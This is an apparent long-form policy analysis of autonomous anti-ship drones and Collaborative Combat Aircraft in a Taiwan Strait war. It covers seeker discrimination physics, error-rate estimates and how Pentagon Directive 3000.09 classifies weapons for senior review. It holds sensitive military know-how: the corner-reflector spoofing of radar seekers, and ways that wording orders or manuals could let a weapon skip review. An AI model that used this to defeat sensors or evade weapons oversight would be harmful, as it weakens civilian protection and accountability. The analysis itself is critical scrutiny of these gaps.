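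An exclusion zone reduces the number of ships inside it. Loftus and Freymann want the allies to coordinate the zone with flag states and the marine insurance market, so that shipowners have both a warning and a financial reason to leave. Once the zone is published, a commander also has better grounds for suspecting a ship that stays. But Taiwan's main west-coast ports face the Strait, and exclusion zones can have severe humanitarian and economic consequences, according to the ICRC's *Waging warfare at sea* (2026). A long campaign would need a corridor for food and fuel, probably to the east coast, and no kill box could overlap it.

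### What the sensors can recognise

Nobody seems to have published tests of how often cheap anti-ship seekers mistake one kind of ship for another in mixed traffic, but simple physics gives a rough idea of what each kind of sensor can do.

A *radar seeker* times the echo from a ship.

Smallest distance it can separate = speed of light ÷ (2 × bandwidth of the signal)

A radar with a bandwidth of 150 MHz can distinguish distances 1 m apart, so it divides a ship into strips 1 m deep. A 200 m ship fills about 200 strips seen from the bow but only about 30 seen from the side. Some strips are brighter than others, and software can compare the pattern with stored examples. The radar resolves much less detail from left to right. With a 2 cm wavelength and a 20 cm antenna, its beam is about 1 km wide at a range of 10 km, so two ships side by side within that width can look like one.

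*Corner reflectors* exploit this weakness. The echo from a reflector with three triangular sides grows with the fourth power of its edge length.

Echo size = 4π × (edge length)⁴ ÷ (3 × wavelength²)

Engineers call this echo size the radar cross-section and give it in square metres, but it measures the echo's strength, not the object's area. At the same wavelength, a reflector with 1 m edges has a cross-section of about 10,000 square metres, which is in the range for real ships. A metal ball would have to be about 115 m across to return as much. A seeker that measures only brightness would mistake a fishing boat carrying one of these reflectors for something much bigger. A better seeker would detect that the echo comes from a single point, so the boat's crew would need to tow a string of reflectors to imitate a ship's length. The San Remo Manual permits ruses like this but forbids warships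 ever to pose as hospital ships or as passenger ships carrying civilians.

An *infrared seeker* detects a ship's heat and outline, by day or night. If its camera is 640 pixels wide and covers 10 degrees, a 200 m ship seen from the side at 10 km spans about 73 pixels and a 20 m fishing boat about 7. At 3 km they span about 244 and 24, enough for software to tell them apart easily. A drone flying at 200 km/h would then be 54 seconds from the ship. *Image matching* compares the outline with a library of known ships. Norway's Naval Strike Missile works roughly this way, according to its maker, but it costs far more than a LUCAS drone. Fog, low cloud and rain shorten the camera's range, while smoke can hide a ship and burning floats can imitate one. Pettyjohn and Campbell expect China to time its landing for good weather, which would also help the defenders' cameras.

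Underwater vehicles can use sound instead. A five-bladed propeller turning 120 times a minute produces ten beats a second, and engines and gears add other tones. Navies could record many Chinese ferries and hospital ships in peacetime, so an *acoustic signature* might identify an individual ship, which a small radar can't do. A crowded fleet mixes the sounds together, rough seas mask them, and a towed noisemaker can imitate them.

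None of these sensors can detect what is in a ferry's hold. A ferry has the same outline whether it carries tanks or evacuees, and nearly the same radar echo and engine noise. A hospital ship is easier to identify with a camera, because of its white paint and red crosses, but harder with radar, because it can be as big as a warship. China's *Peace Ark* is nearly 180 m long, about the size of a large landing ship. Radar also wouldn't show a white flag, or that a ship has stopped to pick up survivors.

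A seeker that can measure a ship's movement could ignore ships that are standing still. That would spare many disabled ships, rescuers and anchored fishing boats, and waste fewer weapons on ships already out of action. But it would fail in the middle layer, where Pettyjohn and Campbell expect most of the large amphibious ships to halt, because the seeker would ignore those too.

### How many attacks would go wrong

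The number of mistakes depends on the sensor and on the mix of ships it meets. If each weapon meets ships at random and attacks the first one its software accepts, then:

Share of attacks on ships to be spared = (S × e) ÷ (S × e + F × a)

S is the number of ships the commander ought to spare, and e is the chance that the weapon accepts one of them as a target if it encounters that ship. F is the number of invasion ships, and a is the same chance for an invasion ship.

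The table assumes 240 invasion ships. Of the 100 drones and 50 Harpoons in one of Pettyjohn and Campbell's raids, about 95 should work, and the table assumes they all search in the same way. The two selective seekers each accept 90 per cent of invasion ships as targets. The starting figure of 60 ships that should be spared is a guess, meant to include fishing boats. It then falls at the rate traffic fell at Hormuz, to 9 after a day and 2 after eight weeks.

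| Ships to spare in the area | Attacks any ship | Wrongly accepts 20% | Wrongly accepts 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 19 | 5 | 1.3 |
| 9 | 3.4 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.04 |

Clearing the traffic for a day prevents slightly more mistaken attacks than fitting the middling seeker, and costs less. Doing both cuts the expected number per raid from 19 to fewer than one. But under the any-ship rule, even two stray ships would be attacked between five and six times in total over a campaign of seven raids.

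The errors may also be worse than the table suggests, because unarmed ships can't shoot back. If half the weapons aimed at the fleet miss or fall to its defences, while every weapon aimed at a fishing boat hits, the 19 mistaken attacks in the top row would be a third of all hits. Mistakes also come in clusters. Suppose 5 of the 9 ships in the second row are ferries carrying civilians, and the best seeker has that type of ferry on its target list. It would accept them as readily as the troop ferries, and the expected number of mistaken attacks would rise from 0.2 to about 2 a raid.

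Out-of-date information about where the fleet is causes the most errors. If the fleet has moved on, leaving 10 invasion ships in the box with 20 others, two-thirds of the attacks by weapons that target any ship would be on the wrong ships. With the best seeker, one attack in ten would still be on the wrong ship, compared with about one in 500 when the fleet was there with nine other ships. The weapon works as well as before, but the error rate rises because the commander has sent it to the wrong place.

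A drone with a picky seeker loses little in a crowded fleet, because if it passes over one warship it will soon meet another, although the escorts get longer to shoot it down. The dilemma that Loftus and Freymann describe is therefore less severe in an attack on a massed landing force, but it remains severe when a single merchant ship may be about to fire hidden missiles, because passing over it could be fatal.

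### Where the problem is easy

Thibeau is right about ships near the beach. Civilian boats would rarely sail towards a landing under fire, and soldiers can see what they are attacking. Even if the invaders came in scattered fishing boats, soldiers could recognise them by where the boats were heading.

The middle layer is easy during the first wave and becomes harder later. Ferries that have unloaded tanks may carry wounded soldiers home, and an empty ferry going back for more troops looks the same from outside. The two sides could agree to give particular ships safe conduct, but the defenders would then need a way to send each ship's route to their weapons.

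In the outer layer, the convoy rule, a dense fleet and probably little other traffic would favor the first raids. Attacks on militia boats with reflectors would mostly waste weapons without breaking the law. Weeks later, with fewer warships and more relief ships about, the same attack order could be reckless. In both periods, drones might also hit Taiwanese and allied craft by mistake. A coded transponder could identify these craft to a drone, but China would try to trace its signal or copy it.

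Telling invasion ships from other ships would be hardest for American drones hunting closer to the Chinese coast, where fishing boats and coastal traders have nowhere else to go. An order to attack any ship would be very difficult to justify there, even on the first day. A drone would need a seeker that recognises particular warships, or an operator who could look at the target.

An underwater vehicle that matches acoustic signatures could avoid attacking known hospital ships, but one that only counts passing ships can't. If the law treats vehicles that count ships as mines, the San Remo Manual requires the defenders to announce that they have laid them, because they could detonate against a ship that isn't a military target. The announcement would also warn the invasion fleet, but avoiding those waters would leave the fleet fewer routes to the beach.

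## Whether the weapons need senior review under Directive 3000.09

If officials class a ship-counting vehicle as a mine, they also exempt it from Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons. Most other autonomous weapons need *senior review* under the directive: top Pentagon officials must approve them before development and again before troops receive them. A drone doesn't need this approval if an operator picks its target, but one that hunts for ships in a kill box probably does, unless the Pentagon argues that the officer who sent it against the invasion fleet had already picked the target.

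### How the directive sorts weapons

The 2023 Department of Defense directive covers guided munitions that can select targets automatically. It doesn't apply to mines, unguided munitions, unexploded ordnance, cyber weapons, unarmed vehicles, or munitions that an operator guides by hand, for example by laser or wire. It therefore probably doesn't cover a fibre-optic drone that a soldier steers into a landing craft, or an unarmed surveillance drone, however autonomous.

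Directive 3000.09 distinguishes the weapons it covers by who selects the target. A semi-autonomous weapon may find and track ships, time its shot and steer itself to impact, provided that an operator decides which target, or which specific group of targets, to attack. Some autonomous weapons are *operator-supervised*, meaning that they are designed to let a person step in and end an attack before it does unacceptable damage.

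The directive includes a flow chart with four questions. If the answer to any of them is yes, the weapon can go through the ordinary buying process without senior review.

- Has a senior review already approved a weapon that isn't substantially different, or does the Pentagon intend to use this one only semi-autonomously?
- Is it an operator-supervised weapon that defends bases or vehicles with people aboard against sudden or massed attacks, and attacks only *materiel* (roughly, equipment as opposed to people)?
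- Is it an operator-supervised weapon that defends uncrewed vehicles or vessels, and attacks only materiel?
- Does it use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against materiel?

The Pentagon added the exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles in 2023, when it expanded Directive 3000.09 from 15 pages to 24. According to Breaking Defense, the longer version imposed no major new limits on autonomous weapons.

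If the answer to all four questions is no, the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve the weapon before formal development. For most programmes, that stage starts after engineers have reviewed a preliminary design. The weapon needs a second approval before fielding, with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replacing the research official. Fielding means making the weapon available for operational use, so exercises and experiments don't count. A weapon that the Pentagon buys ready-made may need only the second approval, because the directive requires both for weapons that the Pentagon develops and then fields.

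People sometimes mistake this review for a ban. In 2021 Colonel Marc Pelini, who worked on requirements for the Pentagon's counter-drone office, said that existing policy required a person in the decision cycle to authorise each engagement, and CSIS called him "simply wrong".

The reviewers must confirm, among other things, that the design allows for appropriate human judgment, that the weapon will finish its attacks within the time and area its commander intended, and that the design and planned use account for the risk to "non-targets". Before fielding, they also look for tests against realistic countermeasures, a legal review, and proof that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly if it misbehaves. If the weapon uses artificial intelligence, the Pentagon's AI principles also apply, including one that calls for the ability to "disengage or deactivate" systems that behave in unintended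 ways. A timer and a working receiver would give a cut-off drone at least some of that ability.

None of these requirements includes a number. Under the directive's definition of acceptable failure, officials must reduce mistaken attacks to "acceptable levels" while still meeting the mission's objectives, so perfection isn't the standard. The three signatories decide how many mistakenly sunk fishing boats are acceptable.

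The service or agency that wants a weapon makes the first decision about its category. A working group of officials from across the Pentagon gives advice on request. The under secretary for acquisition must make sure that buying rules require staff to document any claim that a weapon is exempt. The department should therefore have a record of each exemption, though the public cannot see it.

A new version of an approved weapon needs both approvals again if its algorithms, missions, operating environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures are substantially different. The directive also requires combatant commanders to get approval before using or modifying weapons in ways that fall outside the exemptions. Indo-Pacific Command therefore couldn't turn a semi-autonomous drone into an autonomous one in wartime just by changing its own orders. But the deputy secretary of defense can waive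 the review in a case of "urgent military need".

### The lost-link rule that disappeared

The 2012 edition of the directive required semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms to be designed so that, if they lost communications, for example through jamming, they couldn't select and attack anything an authorised operator hadn't already selected. The 2023 edition doesn't contain that rule.

Dropping the 2012 rule on lost communications probably changed little. A drone built to choose new targets once it is jammed has an autonomous mode, and the exemption from senior review covers only semi-autonomous weapons without such a mode. The Pentagon would therefore have to send the drone to senior review. Under the 2012 edition, it could also have sought approval for the drone as an autonomous weapon. Both editions allow a drone that has lost contact to attack ships nobody picked, if the right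 officials have approved the design.

The old rule would have mattered more for accidents. It required designers to prevent a jammed weapon from drifting onto a new target. Now they have a general duty to make failures unlikely and limit the consequences. The directive lists jamming among the possible causes of failure, and the 2012 definition of failure, which the Federation of American Scientists quoted when it came out, already listed degraded communications. But officials can balance a general duty against the mission, which they couldn't do with a flat prohibition.

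The surviving rule on time and area affects a jammed drone only once it can't finish its attack within those limits. The drone must then break off, because it can't ask an operator whether to continue. While the kill box is open and the drone is inside it, losing the link doesn't require the drone to stop.

This fits what others concluded about the revision as a whole. Human Rights Watch thought the revision had not radically changed the policy, and Lawfare found it close in substance to the original but clearer about which weapons need extra scrutiny.

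### Six weapons on the flow chart

The table runs six weapons through the directive. "Probably" marks an answer that depends on how the Pentagon reads its own text.

| Weapon | Does the directive apply? | Only semi-autonomous? | Other exemption? | Senior review? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switchblade 600, with an operator choosing the target | Yes, unless the operator guides it by hand | Yes | Not needed | No |
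| Drone that locks onto a landing craft an operator has chosen | Yes | Yes, if it can't switch to another craft by itself | Not needed | No |
| One-way drone sent against any ship in a kill box | Yes | Probably not | No, because it isn't defensive | Probably |
| Attack boat in a kill box | Yes | Probably not | No, because it isn't defensive | Probably |
| Underwater vehicle that attacks the fifth ship it detects | Not if it is a mine | No | No, because it isn't defensive | Yes, unless it is a mine |
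| Gun defending a drone boat, whose supervisor loses the link | Yes | No | Probably, if it stops firing without a link | Yes, if the Pentagon intends it to keep firing |

A person picks the Switchblade 600's target and the weapon attacks it, so the flow chart ends at the first question, with no review required. If the maker added software that searches for targets alone, the new version would have an autonomous mode and need review, even if crews seldom used that mode. The weak point is the word "intended". If the software can search alone but the manual forbids it, then on a literal reading the Pentagon doesn't intend that mode and the weapon skips review, even though it is technically able to act autonomously.

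*The drone with a target lock.* The directive expressly allows a semi-autonomous weapon to steer itself onto a selected target. Jamming in the last 18 seconds doesn't change this, because the operator chose the craft before the signal failed. The manufacturer should explain what the drone does if smoke breaks the lock. If it looks for the same craft again, it is still carrying out the operator's choice, but if it switches to whichever craft is nearest, it has selected its own target.

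The one-way drone LUCAS could change categories under the directive. If an operator gives it the coordinates of a building, a person has chosen the target and the drone is semi-autonomous. If it had a radar seeker and software that looks for ships in a kill box, the directive would treat it as an autonomous version of an existing weapon, which needs senior review. Its earlier combat use against Iran wouldn't count as approval for the new version.

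The answers for the attack boat are the same as for the drone, but a boat can wait much longer, and an operator may steer it by remote control for most of the trip. If it starts hunting on its own once jammers cut the link, it has both modes, and the directive says that such weapons need approval. Reviewers must also confirm that trained operators have clear procedures for switching functions on and off. Those procedures failed off California when an operator on the dock released a boat's autonomous mode by mistake.

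Whether the underwater vehicle needs senior review depends on whether it is a mine, because the directive excludes mines but doesn't define them. The vehicle lies in wait and a passing ship sets it off, as with a mine. But it also travels to its position under its own power, and some versions would then head for the ship, as a torpedo does. The old CAPTOR also combined features of both. Mines have their own rules, such as the Hague Convention and the duty to announce minefields, so excluding them from the directive isn't unreasonable. But the exclusion could mean that the weapon people would control least never needs senior review.

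If the Pentagon decides that the vehicle isn't a mine, the answer to all four questions is no and the vehicle goes to review. It would then have trouble meeting the requirement on time and area, because a count of ships doesn't limit either one.

The exemption for defending uncrewed vessels is meant for weapons like a drone boat's gun that shoots down incoming drones while a sailor ashore watches on a screen. If a jammer cuts the link, nobody can stop the gun.

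The definition of an operator-supervised weapon requires that operators be able to intervene when the weapon fails, and the directive counts jamming as a cause of failure. If jamming the boat removes the operator's veto, it's hard to see how the gun ever met the definition. The Pentagon could argue that it did, because the definition concerns how engineers designed the gun, and they designed it with a veto. It could avoid the dispute by sending the gun to senior review, or by making the gun stop when the link drops, though that would leave the boat defenceless at a bad moment. Crewed ships don't have this problem, because a sailor can switch off the Phalanx from inside the hull.

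The exemption also may not apply if the attacker is a small crewed boat. It covers only materiel, a term the directive leaves the Pentagon's dictionary to define, and it doesn't address equipment with people inside.

### Can an officer choose a whole fleet?

The kill-box drone and the attack boat need review only if the officer who opened the box hasn't selected their target. The directive lets an operator select a *specific target group* instead of a single target, such as "a particular flotilla of enemy vessels". Once an operator has chosen the flotilla, a weapon may attack any ship in it and still count as semi-autonomous. A general class of targets or a type, such as a particular model of tank, doesn't qualify.

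Much therefore depends on how the officer words the order. "Attack the landing group that left port at 02:00 and is now 60 km from the coast" identifies a specific flotilla. "Attack any Type 071 landing ship" identifies only a type of ship, so a drone carrying it out is autonomous, even though this order is safer for any ferries nearby. "Attack any ship in this box" identifies neither, so the officer would have to claim that the box contains only the invasion fleet.

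The Pentagon could make a decent case for that claim. An invasion fleet in formation is about as distinct a group as one finds at sea, and an officer with recent intelligence has identified it. The directive also counts missiles that find their target after launch as semi-autonomous if the crew's tactics "maximize the probability" that only the chosen targets are in the seeker's view when it switches on. A Harpoon fired at the fleet fits this description, and a drone that flies straight to the fleet and attacks the first ship it detects does much the same thing.

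The case is much weaker for a drone that searches for an hour. Suppose, as in the earlier examples, that 240 invasion ships and 9 others are scattered at random over 2,400 square km. A seeker that scans a quarter-circle out to 10 km covers about 79 square km at a time, while the kill box covers 600. If other ships are scattered independently, then:

Chance that no other ship is in the area = e^(−number of other ships expected there)

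The seeker's first view should contain about 0.3 other ships on average, which gives a 74 per cent chance that it contains none. The whole box should contain 2.25, so the chance that it contains none is 11 per cent, without counting any ship that sails in during the hour. The directive sets no minimum, but 11 per cent is a poor result for tactics that are supposed to maximise that chance.

A fleet of 240 ships also stretches the directive's idea of a "discrete" group. Its other examples, a flight of aircraft and a formation of tanks, are small and travel together. By the second week, the "fleet" might be a stream of landing ships, empty ferries, militia boats with reflectors and vessels that just happen to be nearby. The ships could also move more than 80 km during a LUCAS drone's three-hour flight, so the drone would need an updated position on the way before anyone could say that it was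 attacking the flotilla its operator had chosen.

The directive is probably best read as treating a drone sent against a named flotilla, with a recent position and a short search, as semi-autonomous, and one told to attack any ship it meets as autonomous and in need of senior review. Pettyjohn and Campbell's outer layer mostly uses drones told to attack any ship they meet.

But the Pentagon classifies a drone by its intended use, because it has to classify the drone when it buys it, possibly years before anyone knows where the fleet will be. A programme office that wanted to avoid the review could write a manual that permits attacks only on named flotillas. In a war, Indo-Pacific Command would then have thousands of drones that could find and attack other targets but weren't allowed to.

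The semi-autonomous label removes the requirement that three senior officials review the weapon together with the plan for using it, and ask what it might hit by mistake. The label wouldn't make a careless attack lawful. Semi-autonomous weapons still have to go through testing and legal review, and their designs must allow for human judgment.

### What is public about Replicator

Nobody outside the government seems to know which Replicator weapons, if any, have been through senior review. Nine months after the 2023 revision, DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reported that officials repeatedly declined to discuss specific weapons, and that this had become something like standard practice. In June 2026, DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reported that the department was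 still "largely unforthcoming" about how it applies the directive. The Congressional Research Service notes that senior officials have not confirmed whether the United States has developed lethal autonomous weapons.

One can still guess at the categories from what the weapons do. The Switchblade 600 is probably exempt from senior review as long as its operators choose the targets. The Ghost-X and C-100 drones are outside the directive if they fly unarmed. A drone interceptor like Fortem's could qualify for one of the defensive exemptions if somebody supervises it. The Altius-600's category depends on its payload, and too little is public to place the Dive-LD or the unnamed boats.

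Anduril, L3Harris and Swarm Aero were hired to supply software that would let drones work together without a link. The biggest unknown is whether that software picks targets. Installing it on a remotely controlled drone creates a new autonomous weapon if it does, but not if it only keeps the drones from colliding and passes along an operator's choices.

In June, a Pentagon official said that the department's AI doesn't choose targets by itself, a statement reprinted in NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. Taken literally, it means that no weapon using AI to choose its own targets had reached the troops by then. Either the reviewers hadn't approved one for fielding, or they had approved one that nobody was yet using in that way. But the official was answering questions about the new targeting doctrine, so the remark is weak evidence about weapons reviews.

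Members of Congress's defence committees should know more, because a 2024 defence law requires the Pentagon to send them a yearly report on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons until the end of 2029, according to the Congressional Research Service. A later law requires the Pentagon to tell Congress about any waiver of the directive.

The directive governs the Pentagon and its components, not Taiwan's forces. A Taiwanese officer could send a Taiwanese drone against any ship in a kill box without Washington's approval, though the law of war would still apply. An American crew firing the same drone from a Taiwanese beach would have to follow the directive. Washington has some influence over weapons it sells, because the Pentagon's under secretary for policy approves the department's position on selling autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons abroad.

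This makes the review less of an obstacle to the Taiwanese hellscape than to the American one. The any-ship rule, the hardest part of the plan to reconcile with the directive, comes from a design for Taiwan.

### The overdue revision

All of this depends on a version of Directive 3000.09 that the Pentagon should already have replaced. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump issued on 5 June, gave the Pentagon 90 days to replace the directive and requires a review every year after that. The Pentagon has missed that deadline, or at least has not published a replacement. Vincent's 2 December account of the memo on the Autonomous Warfare Command lists several deadlines but none for the directive.

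The Pentagon may have revised the directive without releasing the new version, as it did with the targeting doctrine. But the defence secretary has to tell the defence committees about any change within 30 days and explain the reasons, so the Pentagon couldn't legally keep a revision from Congress for long. NSPM-11 also calls for a classified annex on sensitive matters, and some of the rules that matter most for a war with China could end up there.

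The memorandum gives mixed guidance on what the new text should contain. It criticizes "undue bureaucracy" under earlier administrations and calls on officials to remove unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment. Two rounds of signatures from three senior officials would be an obvious thing to cut. But it also calls for military AI to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and "take corrective action as needed".

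No one can monitor or correct a drone that has lost its link. If the Pentagon applied that definition strictly to each drone at each moment, the revised directive would be tougher on cut-off weapons than the current one. The definition was almost certainly not meant that way. It probably refers to software that the Pentagon can test, change and switch off, and a drone could meet that description on the ground but not in the air.

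Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat and Marine Corps veteran, worried that the 90-day deadline was too short to work out the risks. In his 12 June letter to Hegseth, Gallego (2026) warned that weaker safeguards could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths, and then to allies restricting American use of their bases or airspace. He added that an adversary might deliberately trick a hastily fielded weapon into causing such an incident. American drones in a Taiwan war would depend on bases in other countries, so if one mistakenly sank a civilian ferry, the Americans could lose some of the launch sites they needed for the rest of the month.

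Gallego asked whether allies had received briefings about autonomous weapons on or crossing their territory, and whether DAWG had any staff dedicated to preventing civilian harm. He described the existing directive as ensuring that weapons "allow for termination", which slightly overstates the requirement. Only operator-supervised weapons must let a person end an attack once it has started, while others may stop by themselves when they reach their limits.

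### What Congress might require

The Senate Armed Services Committee wants to put much of the directive into law. According to Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, the committee's draft of the 2027 defence policy bill would make the existing review process a legal requirement and set up a database of failures and near misses. The draft would also spell out what human judgment involves. Weapons would have to let operators supervise them, include a way to intervene or end an attack, have a fail-safe that enables manual control, and keep records of how they selected their targets.

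Democrats wrote most of this language, and the committee's Republican majority accepted it. The bill also directs the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons technology.

For hellscape, the requirement to allow for supervision could matter more than anything in the current directive. If it means only that a drone must carry a receiver and obey an order to stop, most kill-box drones could comply cheaply. If it means that someone must be able to intervene during the attack, no drone could legally hunt for targets under heavy jamming. For the defensive gun, the same ambiguity affects only who has to sign off on the weapon.

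Testing is a weak spot in either case. The draft would rely on the Pentagon's independent testing office, whose budget the administration had asked Congress to cut by two-thirds. A separate provision would give the proposed robotics command its own authority over operational testing, according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*, so the command that most wanted the drones would help judge whether they worked.

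The shorter House version tells the Pentagon to update the directive and consider many of the same issues, but leaves the decisions to the department. No final bill seems to have emerged by the end of November.

### Two ways to fix the definitions

Some analysts think the directive's categories are the problem. In *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, a Just Security article, Tan (2026) proposes keeping the existing definitions and updating them. For the Taiwan Strait, the update could be small. The Pentagon could clarify whether a kill box can count as a specific target group, whether a supervised weapon keeps that status when its link fails, and whether a vehicle that lies in wait for ships is a mine. It could also classify weapons by what they can do instead of what the Pentagon intends, which would cover drones that can operate autonomously but whose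 manuals forbid it.

CSIS wants to go further and count orchestration software as a weapon system too. The current directive excludes systems that aren't weapons, so the Pentagon could exempt this software by treating it as a planning tool. Under the CSIS definition, the software itself would need senior review.

The CSIS proposal deals better with a raid in which one program assigns a hundred drones, but it is harder to decide which software it should cover. Software that merges radar tracks also influences which ship a drone attacks, and if every such program needed three signatures, reviewers would have far more to examine than the handful of new weapons they see now. Neither proposal would affect the any-ship drone if the Pentagon kept treating a fleet as a single target that somebody had already chosen.

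## What a pilot decides for Collaborative Combat Aircraft

The Air Force says a person will decide every weapon release by its *Collaborative Combat Aircraft* (CCAs), uncrewed jets that fly alongside piloted fighters and take orders from the pilots. That is a firmer promise than anyone has made about the drones meant to attack the invasion fleet. CCAs aren't part of hellscape, but they would fight in the same war, probably against the Chinese aircraft that jam links and hunt for launchers. The promise is easier to keep for a few expensive jets near a pilot than for a hundred cheap drones far from anyone. Jamming, the loss of the pilot or an incoming missile could still make it impossible to keep.

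### The programme in late 2026

In 2021 General Mark Kelly, then head of Air Combat Command, said analysis showed that the American fighter fleet would not succeed in plausible wars over the Taiwan Strait. CSIS's 2024 paper *The Department of Defense's Collaborative Combat Aircraft Program* quotes him and cites Mitchell Institute figures showing that by 2022 the Air Force had less than half the aircraft it had in 1990. About 80 per cent of its fighters were past their planned service lives. CCAs would add missiles, sensors and jammers at a lower price than more piloted jets.

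The Air Force has two models, General Atomics' YFQ-42A Vengeance and Anduril's YFQ-44A Fury. The Y marks a prototype, and the Air Force dropped it when it ordered production versions of both in June 2026. It did not disclose the value of the contracts or how many jets each company will build, according to Military Times' *US Air Force awards first CCA production contracts to General Atomics, Anduril* (2026).

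The Air Force has quickly raised the number of CCAs it plans to buy. In June it expected to buy more than 150 by the end of the decade. *Fleet Of At Least 500 Collaborative Combat Aircraft By 2032* (Trevithick, 2026) reports that by September it wanted at least 500 by 2032. The long-term goal is still about 1,000. That figure dates from 2023, when an official assumed two CCAs for each of about 500 advanced fighters, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Air Force Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA)* (2025). At that ratio, 500 CCAs would go with 250 fighters.

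Colonel Timothy Helfrich, who oversees the Air Force's fighter purchases, says a CCA costs a third as much as an F-35A. Breaking Defense's *In first, Air Force fires live shot off CCA wingman drone* (2026) puts the F-35A's average price at around $83 million, so a CCA would cost about $28 million. The Air Force asked for $996.5 million to buy CCAs in fiscal 2027, which would pay for about 36 if all of it went to aircraft. General Atomics says it is already building its model with its own money while the government's funding plans advance.

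The Air Force buys the software separately. At a panel described by a retired Air Force general in *An Inside Look at the Air Force's Robot Wingmen* (Cantwell, 2026), Helfrich divided it into *flight autonomy*, which keeps the jet flying safely, and *mission autonomy*, which directs it as a weapon. The Air Force wants to be able to replace the mission software without changing the flight software. It chose six companies to compete on mission autonomy and paid three of them, Anduril, RTX Collins Aerospace and Shield AI, to start immediately. It plans to name a main supplier by summer 2027, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force advances future of air superiority with CCA contracts*, so nobody yet knows whose software would interpret a pilot's orders in a war.

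In July a Fury fired an AIM-120, the standard American radar-guided air-to-air missile, at a digital target over the Mojave Desert. Breaking Defense called the missile a live munition, but an Air Force spokesperson said it was inert, according to Air Force Times' *Air Force completes first-ever CCA live-fire test with Anduril YFQ-44A* (2026). In November a Vengeance fired an AIM-120 from its internal weapons bay, a first for this kind of drone according to Rogoway's *YFQ-42A Vengeance Fires Its First Missile* (2026).

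The test most relevant to human control came in October, when an F-22 pilot directed a Fury in flight. *US Air Force F-22 pilot controls unmanned FQ-44 in flight* (Stassis, 2026) reports that the pilot gave high-level directives and the drone's software carried them out, including simulated combat tasks. It was the first time an F-22 pilot had controlled a Fury from the cockpit, according to *F-22 Pilot Controls FQ-44 Fighter Drone From The Cockpit* (Trevithick, 2026), so whoever ordered the July shot wasn't in an F-22. The Air Force doesn't seem to have announced a test in which a fighter pilot orders a CCA to fire a real missile. Both models were due to fly in an exercise called Emerald Flag in December.

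### One air engagement, step by step

A pilot who "decides to fire" makes one choice in a longer sequence. The table splits an attack on an enemy fighter into seven steps. The entries for authorising and launching are based on Air Force and company statements about the July shot. The others are based partly on how existing fighters use the AIM-120.

| Step | What the CCA does | What the pilot does | What the Air Force has not settled in public |
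|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | Takes in the target's position from other aircraft or its own sensors | May do nothing | Whether one sensor's report is enough |
| Identify | Can compare the target with stored examples | Judges whether it is hostile | How certain the pilot must be |
| Assign | Can work out which jet is best placed | Orders a jet to engage | Whether the order may cover a group or an area |
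| Authorise | Waits | Decides to release the weapon | How long the permission lasts |
| Launch | Flies into position and fires | Can cancel while the link holds | How long the software may wait for a better shot |
| Guide | Sends the missile updates until its own radar takes over | May watch | Who sends the updates if the CCA is lost |
| Break off | Obeys an order to stop, or turns away to survive | Gives the order | What the CCA does if no order can reach it |

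In the July test, Anduril's software took in a target track, an operator told the jet to engage, and the jet fired. The test covered assigning a target, authorising the attack and launching the weapon. It hardly involved identification, the step where a person's judgment matters most, because the Air Force used a simulated target.

The Air Force has said unusually plainly that a human must authorise weapons release. In February 2026 it said that a human keeps this authority "throughout development and testing" (DefenseScoop, 2026), which left open what would happen after testing. Its July announcement, *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program*, removed that limit. It says that "CCA will not autonomously employ weapons" and that the decision belongs exclusively to a human operator who "maintains command and control of the platform at all times". It also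 quotes General Dale White, who manages the Pentagon's most important weapons programmes, as saying the tests showed that the jets can carry out the weapon sequence "autonomously within pilot-defined parameters".

The two statements are compatible if the parameters concern one target that the pilot has picked. UK Defence Journal interprets the arrangement roughly that way: a person sets the parameters and authorises the attack, and the aircraft carries out parts of what follows. But the parameters could also be a block of airspace and a period of time. The CCA would then have a kill box, and the pilot could still claim to have authorised whatever it shot down there.

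Pilots have a reason to hand over some of the sequence, because they may have little time to decide. Two jets flying toward each other at 900 km/h each close 30 km a minute. If they start 80 km apart, a decision that takes a minute leaves 50 km between them, while one that takes ten seconds leaves 75 km. The pilot can also avoid the delay by deciding early, for example by telling the CCA to shoot a particular aircraft once it comes within 50 km. The pilot still chooses the target, and the software chooses when to fire. If the pilot learns before then that the aircraft is friendly, they can cancel the order, provided the link works.

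### Kendall's argument that approval would lose

Frank Kendall, who pushed the CCA programme forward as Air Force secretary under President Biden, doubted that a force could win if a person had to approve each engagement. "If the human is in the loop, you will lose," he told the Reagan National Defense Forum in December 2023. According to the U.S. Air Force's *DAF leaders emphasize adapting AI for warfighting success*, he said people could supervise the AI and watch what it was doing, but thought they would lose if they tried to intervene. He reasoned that a machine can do the same thing faster than a person, and he called time the critical parameter on the battlefield.

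If Kendall is right, giving a supervisor the power to stop the system fails too, because nobody would want to use that power if it meant losing the fight. People would contribute mainly beforehand, by testing the software and deciding where to send it. Kendall suggested as much at the forum when he said that the law applies to people, not machines, and that the challenge was working out whom to hold responsible for what the AI does.

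Seven months later he sounded more cautious. In Breaking Defense's *When AI makes a fatal mistake, who’s to blame?* (2024), he said the policy was "meaningful human control of the application of force" and that the Air Force would keep it. But he saw a lot of "gray space" in how certain someone must be that an aircraft is a threat, and in how much risk to civilians is acceptable. He also couldn't say who should answer for a mistake. The possibilities he listed were the person who used the weapon, the designer, the tester and someone in the chain of command.

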